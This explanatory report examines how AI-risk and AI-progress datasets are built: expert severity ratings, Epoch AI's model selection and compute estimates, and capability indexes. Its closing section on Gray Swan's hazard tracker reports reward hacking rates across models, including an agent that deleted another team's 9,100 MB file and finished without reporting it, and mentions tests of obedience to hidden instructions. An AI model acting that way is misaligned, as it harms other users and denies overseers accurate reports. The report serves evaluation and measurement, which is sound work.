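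Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The expected severity is the average of the levels weighted by these probabilities:

expected severity = 1*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅

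Different beliefs can produce the same score. An expert who put 80% on "substantial" harm (3) and 20% on "catastrophic" harm (5) would score a risk at 3.4. So would an expert who put 60% on "substantial" and 40% on "severe" (4) and saw no chance of catastrophe. The study therefore reports the probability of catastrophe separately.

The experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, while in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts. These were the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual:

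| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

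The order within this table means very little, because only 0.05 points separate the top from the bottom and the intervals overlap. Comparing the table with the repository is more useful. Competitive dynamics, the race between developers or states, accounts for only about 1% of the published risks but ties for the highest severity. Unfair discrimination appears in more documents than any other subdomain but isn't in the top five for severity. If the experts are even roughly right, the number of rows a risk has in the repository is a bad guide to how much it matters.

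Each expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most, this time from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, but only 26.8% of experts picked it, compared with the 12.5% expected if they had chosen at random. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may worry about things the severity scale doesn't capture, or that risks outside their own fields may stand out to them.

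The experts agreed more about who is responsible. They gave the most responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI, and considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable. They thought the information, finance and national security sectors were the most exposed.

#### What "catastrophic" means here

Experts in the study gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates as if the risks were independent, because the outcomes are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts about the combined probability. That calculation would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

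The definition of catastrophe is also broad. It covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy and privacy. If the first two thresholds were equivalent, a human life would be worth $100,000. A 10% chance of catastrophe could therefore mean a 10% chance of very expensive fraud, and readers who picture mass death will misunderstand it. The curators first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. This left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss is too large to be "severe" and too small to be "catastrophic".

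The panel is another reason for caution. Nearly four fifths of its members came from Europe or North America. Some nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Earlier forecasting research also found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than do superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues had a fair reason for choosing specialists, since rating 24 technical risks requires detailed knowledge, but that doesn't make the probabilities well calibrated.

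The effect of mitigations is even less certain, because the experts had only a one-sentence description of them and may have imagined quite different policies. The study also can't fill the gap on AI welfare, because its severity scale had no category for harm to AI systems and experts found the welfare question confusing, which led the curators to leave those results out of their main charts.

The rankings are still the best available supplement to the repository, as long as readers treat them as the opinions of a particular group in late 2025. The percentages are much less reliable than the finding that experts' priorities don't match how much is published about each risk.

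### Adding mitigations and laws

The MIT team has a separate database of mitigations, which *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) defines as actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk. The Delphi panel didn't judge which mitigations would work. To build the database, the researchers chose widely discussed documents that proposed mitigations, then extracted and grouped them. This was a rapid evidence scan, which is quicker and less exhaustive than the search behind the repository. They tried using language models to extract and classify the mitigations, but the results were mixed and people did the work instead.

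The draft *AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy* has categories such as access management, which includes verifying customers' identities, and staged deployment, in which a developer gives more people access to a system only after further safety checks. An entry in the database means only that someone has proposed the measure, not that anyone has shown it to work, although the database's definition of a mitigation seems to imply that it does work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative instructs AI assistants that answer questions about its data to keep mitigations separate from evidence of their effectiveness.

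The other extension covers laws and policies. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory maintains AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, a living collection of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) began using a language model to identify which of the repository's risks these documents address. The pilot covered more than 950 documents, and the April 2026 update covered over 1,000 (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026). The model also labels details such as the industries a document covers and whether it is in force.

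Before the pilot, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET's page on the pilot. Six documents and 24 subdomains give only 144 judgements about risk, whereas the full collection requires about 24,000. A test that small can help to choose a model but can't establish how often the model is wrong about each subdomain, especially those that few laws mention.

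The curators have since found systematic errors. The *AI Governance Map* warns that the model tends to mark a document as covering a risk when the text only contains governance language. An older page about the map listed "governance failure" among the most covered risks, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative added that this conclusion was unusable because the model had misapplied the term. The error may have arisen because nearly every law mentions oversight, but few discuss what happens when it fails.

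learnbydoingwithsteven reports in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* that the April update replaced a five-point scale of coverage with three levels (none, minimal and good) and changed the model's instructions to make it less overconfident. Fewer levels should make the labels more consistent, but the model can still label a risk as covered when it isn't. On its *AI Governance* page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative calls the patterns indicative and says they need further validation.

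The choice of documents also limits the map. Most are in English and from the United States, mainly at the federal level, and many are only proposals. If few of them address a risk, Congress may have neglected it, or state or foreign laws outside the collection may already deal with it.

*Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a website, available since April 2026, where users can choose a subdomain and see its published risks, recorded incidents and governance documents side by side. The website doesn't yet systematically link each risk to the measures that might reduce it.

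Readers can easily find a subdomain in the Navigator with many published risks and few incidents, but the reason for the gap is harder to determine. The danger may not have materialised, or it may be causing harm that journalists don't notice. The curators can also create a false gap when they classify incidents, because they put each incident under one domain even if it belongs in several. Michaels and colleagues therefore limit the comparisons that the site offers and leave readers to draw the connections themselves.

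## How AI models are selected and their training compute estimated

People mostly use Epoch AI's dataset of AI models to work out how fast AI development is speeding up. On a page updated on 5 November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Like an incident count, this figure depends on what the curators include. It also relies on estimates of training compute, because several leading developers no longer publish the details needed to calculate it.

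### Which models get in

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets three conditions for entry:

- reliable documentation shows that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning
- the model has a component that learns, rather than being a fixed algorithm
- somebody has actually trained it

For example, the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, an early learning machine, qualifies even though it has no paper of its own, because other sources confirm that it existed. A historically important theoretical work on the same kind of machine doesn't qualify, because it has no trained model.

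These conditions are easy to meet. Epoch AI's *Records* counts 3,731 models, well above the "over two thousand" in the dataset's overview. Only 1,128 of them (30%) have a label showing why they are "notable", and most published trends use this smaller group or part of it. A model can become notable in five ways:

1. **State of the art.** There is good reason to believe that it was the best model of its time at a task of real interest. The usual evidence is a score on a recognised benchmark, a standard test for comparing models.
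2. **Citations.** It has more than 5,000.
3. **Use.** It has more than a million monthly users.
4. **Training cost.** It cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
5. **Historical significance.** It marked a significant advance, even if other methods performed better at the time.

Epoch AI's staff can also add a model that they consider equally notable for another reason, such as unusually low cost for its performance.

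The training cost rule is a problem for anyone measuring growth in compute, because cost and compute are nearly the same quantity. The database includes an expensive model even if it performs badly, but includes a cheap one only if it is remarkable for some other reason. Citations take years to accumulate, so new models qualify more often under the other rules. When a developer releases several sizes of a model, the curators prefer the one that used the most compute. These factors probably make the compute trend somewhat steeper among notable models than among all models.

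The definition of "notable" has also changed. Epoch AI's analysis of data up to May 2024 set the citation threshold at 1,000 and had no cost criterion, and Epoch AI's FAQ still gives the threshold as 1,000. Counts of notable models from different years may therefore use different definitions.

The curators find new models by running a weekly automated Google search and following news, benchmarks and the main developers. They aim to add the most prominent releases within days, but others can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models released since 2018. The database has only 215 models from before 2010, mostly taken from textbooks and reviews.

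These delays lead to undercounts of models from recent years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which used a snapshot from 12 February 2026, found fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. Some of that drop may be due to 2025 models that had not yet been added.

### Top ten or a fixed threshold

The dataset has two subsets based on training compute. "Frontier" models were among the top 10 by compute when they were released, and "large-scale" models were trained with at least 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP).

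The frontier threshold rises as developers train larger models, so the frontier subset follows the biggest training runs. The large-scale threshold is fixed, so a growing number of ordinary models cross it. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), at least 324 models were probably above 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable.

To see why the two subsets give different trends, suppose developers always release the same number of models in each tenfold band of compute, up to some maximum.

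| | Largest model: 10²⁴ FLOP | Largest model: 10²⁶ FLOP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands above the fixed threshold | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Typical model above the fixed threshold | 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁴ | × 10 |
| Largest model | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | × 100 |

The training compute of the largest model grew a hundredfold, but that of the typical large-scale model grew only tenfold because smaller models kept lowering the average. A fixed threshold is useful for counting how many models have reached a given level of compute, which is why some laws use one, but it understates growth among the largest models.

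The frontier subset has a different weakness because its threshold can never fall. If developers spent a year training smaller models, hardly any would qualify, and a chart of frontier models would show a gap instead of a decline.

Epoch AI's overview of the dataset defines the frontier as the top 10 models, but the database's "frontier model" field marks only the top 5. The cut-off changes the number of frontier models but hardly affects the growth rate. When Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20, growth from 2010 to May 2024 stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year.

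### Two ways to estimate training compute

If a developer publishes a model's training compute, the curators copy it into the database. Otherwise they mainly use the two methods in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. One counts the arithmetic that the training required:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. If a model goes through its data more than once, the tokens are counted again on each pass.

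The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical maximum speed that goes into training the model. It is typically 30–50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

#### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about its Llama 3.1 405B model to estimate its training compute with both methods. Most of the inputs are in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The chip time comes from a copy of Meta's model card on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, and the peak speed of the H100 chips comes from their maker, NVIDIA. Several of these inputs are easy to confuse with similar numbers in the same sources.

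| Input | Value | Easy to confuse with |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | 402 billion, the ideal size predicted by Meta's formula |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 16.55 trillion, the ideal amount of data predicted by the same formula |
| Chip time | 30.84 million chip-hours | 39.3 million, the total for three Llama models |
| Peak speed | 989 trillion FLOP per second | 1,979 trillion, the speed with a less precise number format |
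| Utilisation | 41% on 16,384 chips (38–43% across set-ups) | – |

Counting operations gives:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

For the hardware method, chip-hours already combine the number of chips with the time, and there are 3,600 seconds in an hour:

(30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600) × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware estimate is about 19% higher. The lowest and highest utilisation that Meta reported give 4.2 × 10²⁵ and 4.7 × 10²⁵, so the choice of utilisation doesn't explain the whole gap.

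Two other things could explain the gap between the two estimates. Meta spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, but interruptions took up some of the rest. If the chip-hours include that lost time, the hardware estimate could be up to a tenth too high. The formula's factor of six also leaves out some of the computation used to compare tokens with each other. NVIDIA gives 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations for training this model on a single sequence, which is 9% more than the formula gives for 8,192 tokens. Adding 9% to the formula estimate and taking a tenth off the hardware estimate brings both to about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

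Meta's published total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ is exactly what the formula produces, so Meta probably used the same formula. The hardware estimate is a more independent check, so its agreement with the formula is better evidence than Meta's total, although Meta also supplied the chip-hours and utilisation behind it.

#### Which method to trust

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. If Meta hadn't published its utilisation figure, the typical range of 30–50% would have given an estimate between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Only 63 of the 3,731 models have a figure for this kind of utilisation.

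Even some of those 63 may not be measurements. Epoch AI uses Llama 2 70B as its example of a well-documented record. The notes give a hardware estimate of 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, based on an assumed 40% utilisation, and an operation count of 8.4 × 10²³. The record also lists a utilisation of 41.91975017%. Dividing 8.1 × 10²³, roughly the midpoint of the two estimates, by the chips' maximum output gives exactly this number. Someone seems to have calculated the utilisation from the compute estimate, so using it to check that estimate would be circular.

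Operations can also be miscounted. Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. If a model had a trillion parameters but used only 50 billion per token, putting the full trillion into the formula would overestimate its compute twentyfold. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some software counts a combined multiplication and addition as one operation rather than two, which would halve the total.

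### When developers don't publish the inputs

Llama 3.1's level of disclosure is becoming unusual. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their most resource-intensive models. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), training compute is among the information developers disclose least. Their average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the 2025 edition used new indicators and added companies.

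The curators then have to estimate compute indirectly. For GPT-4, they used second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. For other models, they infer compute from benchmark scores:

1. They collect models with known compute and their scores on many benchmarks.
2. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve that relates compute to score.
3. They use the curves to find how much compute would normally produce the scores of the undisclosed model.
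4. They combine the result with anything known about the developer's computing resources.

This method works only if the undisclosed model turns compute into test scores about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curves. If its developer had found better training data or methods, the model would score higher for the same compute, and the curators would overestimate its training compute. Epoch AI reduces this problem by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency. For leading language models from 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. But a developer that keeps its compute secret may also keep its methods secret, so it's hard to know which models are similarly efficient.

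Researchers also have to leave these estimates out when they study how compute affects performance, because the curators calculated the compute from the performance. A database field shows which method the curators used, so these estimates are easy to exclude.

#### Confidence labels

Each record has one label for the uncertainty of its compute, parameter count and dataset size. The label reflects the least certain of the three, which is usually compute.

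| Label | The true value should be within a factor of | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer published the figure or nearly all the inputs |
| Likely | 10 | An important detail is missing, such as the number format |
| Speculative | 31 | Most of the inputs are guesses within a plausible range |

These are meant to be 90% intervals, so the true value should fall outside the range for about one estimate in ten. For GPT-4, which is typical of the speculative category, Epoch AI estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A factor of 31 in each direction gives a range of about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that range covers more than four years of growth.

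A trend based on many models is more reliable than any one of these estimates, because overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. But they won't if the errors share a cause. If the curators estimate compute from benchmark scores for most of the newest models, and those scores have risen because of better methods rather than more compute, those estimates will all be too high.

#### How many models have an estimate

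Epoch AI has a training compute figure for 1,429 of its 3,731 models, or 38%. That share isn't a good guide to coverage of the leading models, because the database includes many small and old ones. The frontier subset can't be used to measure coverage either, because a model needs a compute estimate to be in the top 10. A huge model without an estimate is left out of the trend.

The closest published figure is for notable models with their own training run. In 2023 there were 70 such models, and 44 of them (63%) had training compute estimates. Since 2010, the number with estimates has grown by 18% a year and the total by 12%, so the share with estimates has roughly doubled. Epoch AI extrapolated both trends and projected that 61 of 88 models (69%) would have estimates in 2025 and 140 of 155 (90%) in 2030.

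Expecting coverage to keep improving looks optimistic now that the biggest developers disclose less. The curators could still raise coverage by making more indirect estimates, but a growing share of the data would then be speculative. Some compute estimates are missing only because the curators haven't made them yet. Epoch AI's *Database updates* explains that they often add a model first and estimate its compute later.

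Epoch AI's database may be missing the largest training runs. In a summary from July 2026 or later, Epoch still lists xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the fivefold annual trend had continued, someone would have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP within a year. Either nobody did, or developers haven't published enough for anyone to tell. Readers can't tell from the database which is true, and the two possibilities have very different implications for the speed of AI development.

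Missing data also weakens comparisons between countries. US models appear to use more compute than Chinese ones, but Stanford HAI warns that recent comparisons can't be fully confirmed because US developers haven't reported their compute directly.

### One database, several growth rates

The growth rates below come from Epoch AI's analysis of data up to May 2024, except the last, which comes from its 2026 summary.

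| Models | Period | Growth per year | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| Top 10 by compute | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
| Top 10, without two AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| Top 10, with the AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 |
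| Top 10 language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |
| Frontier language models | 2020 to 2026 | 5× | 4–6 |

These differences in annual growth rate become much larger as they compound. Over five years, compute grows by a factor of about 1,200 at 4.1 times a year, about 4,200 at 5.3 times, and about 77,000 at 9.5 times.

The 9.5 figure is the easiest to misuse because much of the growth it measures came from a one-time catch-up. Language models started out much smaller than the largest AI systems of 2017 and caught up around 2020. After that, the top language models grew about fivefold a year, much like the frontier as a whole.

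The starting year also affects the estimated growth rate at the frontier. Growth was faster before about 2018, perhaps because early experiments used far less compute than was available and developers could scale them up quickly, though Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation. The date and size of the slowdown also depend on whether the estimate includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards, which lowers the recent rate from 4.2 to 3.3. Leaving them out seems reasonable for anyone interested in language models, but a reader who saw only one of the two rates wouldn't know that this choice had been made.

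Changing the definition of "frontier" had an even bigger effect. Epoch AI used to define frontier models as those whose compute was well above the average for a two-year window. On the same data from 2010 to May 2024, that definition gives growth of 3.7 times a year, compared with 5.3 for the top 10.

The choice between tracking notable models and tracking frontier models would have mattered to a forecaster in June 2020, just after OpenAI released GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP). Training compute had been growing by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Projecting GPT-3's compute forward to March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, gives about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the slower rate and 7 × 10²⁵ at the faster one. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is between the two.

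Missing values can change a rate even after the subset is fixed. Epoch AI divided the growth in training compute of top-10 models since 2018 into chip speed (1.41 times a year), number of chips (1.69) and training time (1.53). Multiplying these gives about 3.6, less than the 4.2 measured directly, because each figure comes from a different set of models. When the researchers used only models with all three values, they got 4.3. The intervals in the table don't cover this sort of problem, because they come from repeatedly resampling the models in the database and can't account for models that aren't in it.

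For most purposes, the best single figure for growth in training compute is four to five times a year, which Epoch AI recommended in 2024 for both notable and frontier models. The current headline figure of five times a year is for frontier language models since 2020, while Epoch AI's data page in September 2025 gave 4.4 times a year for notable models since 2010. These two figures cover different models and periods, so the difference between them is not evidence that growth has accelerated.

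### How entries are checked

The *Epoch Database Guide*, from early 2024, is the fullest account of how Epoch AI checks its data. Staff, contractors and volunteers could propose entries. A reviewer made sure the required fields were complete, compared the model's size and compute with those of similar models, and checked that the confidence label was justified. Reviewers weren't expected to redo the whole calculation, but the guide recommended thorough spot checks of work by new contributors. Entries marked "Unverified" or "Wrong" didn't appear in the public view of notable models.

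Comparing a model with its peers catches errors such as a misplaced decimal point. It is less likely to catch a factor-of-two error from using the wrong peak speed, because models released in the same year often differ by much more than that. It could also make a reviewer suspicious of a correct but surprising figure.

Notes in the records are a better safeguard because they let outsiders repeat the calculation, as with Llama 2. About 45% of records have notes on at least one field. Anyone can download the data and report mistakes by email.

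Epoch AI has published an error rate for at least one field, the number format used in training. A language model now identifies the format, and it was wrong for 4% of 192 test models. An error rate for training compute would be far more useful. The curators could estimate one by hiding the published figures for models such as Llama 3.1, asking staff to estimate them indirectly, and counting how often the true value fell within the confidence label's range.

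## How capability and behaviour scores are collected and combined

Curators use benchmarks to measure what a model can do, since training compute only measures how much arithmetic went into it. Epoch AI finds that most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the test can no longer separate them. Older models score close to zero on new tests, so those tests can't separate them either. Anyone who wants to track progress for longer than a few years therefore has to link old tests to new ones.

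### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. Its staff look for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Each test must produce a score between 0 and 1, which rules out ratings based on head-to-head contests between models. A model needs at least four results to get an ECI score. Epoch runs some of the tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards. Many of the scores on older tests come from model developers' own reports.

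The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It assumes that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and α is the slope, which is steep when a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Software fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to match all the recorded scores as closely as possible.

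Models that have taken more than one test provide the links. In this invented example, both tests have a slope of 0.2, and model A is fixed at 130 to set the scale:

| | Old test | New test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not tested | 130 |
| Model B | 88% | 12% | 140 |
| Model C | Not tested | 50% | 150 |

Model A scored 50% on the old test, so that test's difficulty is 130. Model B scored 88% on the old test, which with this slope puts its capability 10 points above the test's difficulty, at 140. It scored 12% on the new test, which puts it 10 points below that test's difficulty, so the new test's difficulty is 150. Model C scored 50% on the new test, so its capability is also 150, which is 20 points higher than model A's, although the two never took the same test.

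The comparison depends on model B. If B had seen some of the old test's questions during training and scored 92%, its estimated capability would rise to about 142. The new test would then seem harder, and model C would also gain two points without answering any more questions. In the real index, many models link the tests, so one bad result matters much less, but an error that affects many models in the same way would still spread to other scores. Because the scores are calculated jointly, a model's ECI can also change when nobody has tested it again.

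#### Reading the scores

Epoch AI's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 in November 2026.

The top score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI puts the rate for other models at only 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the top score would have risen from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 168 by November 2026, and Fable 5.2 is well above that.

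Small leads are less informative. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The intervals overlap, so the order of the two models is uncertain. In 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian method, which produces many plausible sets of values instead of one best fit. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, analysts can count how often one model beats another across the plausible sets.

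Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new method has a weakness at the top of the scale. An S-shaped curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability unless the curators "clip" it to something slightly lower. In the example above, clipping to 99% would put a model 23 points above the test's difficulty, and clipping to 99.9% would put it 35 points above. In practice, the model's other results would shrink this difference. Still, the choice of clipping value should matter very little, because a test that a model has completely solved contains little information about how good the model is.

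#### Whether one number is enough

Epoch AI argues for a single scale on the grounds that models good at one test tend to be good at others. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two tests rank the models in exactly the same order. The median was still 0.68 for tests in different categories. But part of this agreement is expected when models differ greatly in age and size, since a recent large model will beat an old small one on almost any test. The correlation is less informative about how the top few models rank, which is what most leaderboard readers want to know.

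Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows how the choice of tests changes a score. It keeps the difficulty of each test fixed and recalculates capability from one subject's tests, such as mathematics, so a model could score 160 in mathematics and 155 in general. These specialised scores can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at programming, because Epoch rescales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

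The general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch added 34 to produce a Cyber ECI. "General capability" in the ECI therefore means capability at tasks for which people have built suitable tests.

### The Artificial Analysis basket

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calculates its Intelligence Index by averaging the results of tests it chooses. Version 5.0.1 has nine tests, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. They fall into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general ability), each of which makes up 25% of the total, according to Raschka. Mistral Large 4, for example, scored 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in the four categories, for a total of about 26. If knowledge work counted for 40% and the others for 20% each, its total would be 29. Neither set of weights is more correct, but the choice could easily change the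 ranking of models with similar totals.

Artificial Analysis runs every test itself, according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, so developers can't choose which results to submit and the models face the same procedure.

Its disadvantage is that scores from before and after a change of tests can't be compared directly. Version 4.0, released in January 2026, replaced saturated knowledge tests with harder business tests. VentureBeat reports that the top models had scored 73 on the previous version and now scored around 50. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives GPT-5.2 the highest score, 51. By August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, had reached 63 on version 4.1.1. A chart that ignored the version numbers would show the best AI of August 2026 as worse than the best AI of late 2025. To compare models across versions, someone has to retest the older ones on whatever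 has changed.

Even a minor update can affect the scores. Version 4.1.1 changed the AI models that grade some of the answers, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores and largely the same rankings. The increase came from better graders rather than any improvement in the tested models.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses capability as a length of time. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of its tasks, most of which involve software or research. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts. A time horizon is easier to understand than an ECI score of 174, and human working times measure difficulty independently of other models' scores.

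METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rates, with task length measured in doublings. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, the curve crosses 50% one doubling above one hour, so the time horizon is two hours. If there are ten four-hour tasks and the model completes three instead of two, that one extra task raises the horizon by 18%, to about 2 hours 22 minutes.

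*How to game the METR plot* objects to this dependence on a few long tasks, and to how much the result depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The objection is strongest for the newest models. Once a model completes nearly every task in the suite, there are few failures from which to estimate the 50% point, and the curve must be extrapolated beyond METR's tasks.

In January 2026, METR responded to the shortage of tasks by enlarging its suite from 170 to 228, adding 73 and dropping 15 (METR, 2026). It also moved to different testing software and changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities to cheat. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had a time horizon under the first version. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but the growth trend looked slightly different.

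Two months later, METR (2026) revised its estimates without adding new tasks, after finding a mistake in its regularisation, a part of the calculation that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less. METR warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as the task suite saturated.

When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year means nearly three doublings, so a 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress. That difference matters a lot when comparing two models released in the same month, but very little over several years.

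METR chooses the tasks and runs the tests itself, as Artificial Analysis does for its index. This testing takes staff time, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results for some models take a long time to appear or never do. METR publishes its raw results and analysis code, so outsiders can fit a different curve to the data.

### Gray Swan's record of cheating

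The Frontier Hazard Tracker records how models behave rather than how capable they are. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched it on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Its researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish every result, according to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Some tests measure how well a model resists requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. Others cover flattery, manipulative design and obedience to instructions hidden in material an agent reads.

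The test that drew the most attention measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to appear successful without doing the job properly. It runs 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

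| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The score is the mean cheating rate across the 25 scenarios, so each scenario can add at most four percentage points. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, almost the same as Fable 5.2. A second model that cheated in 5% of runs in every scenario would score 5% and rank just below the first. If Gray Swan added two more scenarios in which the first model always cheated, that model's score would rise to 11% and it would rank below the second.

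Opus 5.5's interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the ranking near the top is uncertain. The gap between top and bottom is much more certain. To reach 62.8%, Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, so a few unlucky choices can't explain its score.

Models rank differently depending on the kind of misbehaviour tested. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the first seven places for reward hacking, but Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions. Resistance to hidden instructions probably matters more when choosing a model for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

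#### How much the setting matters

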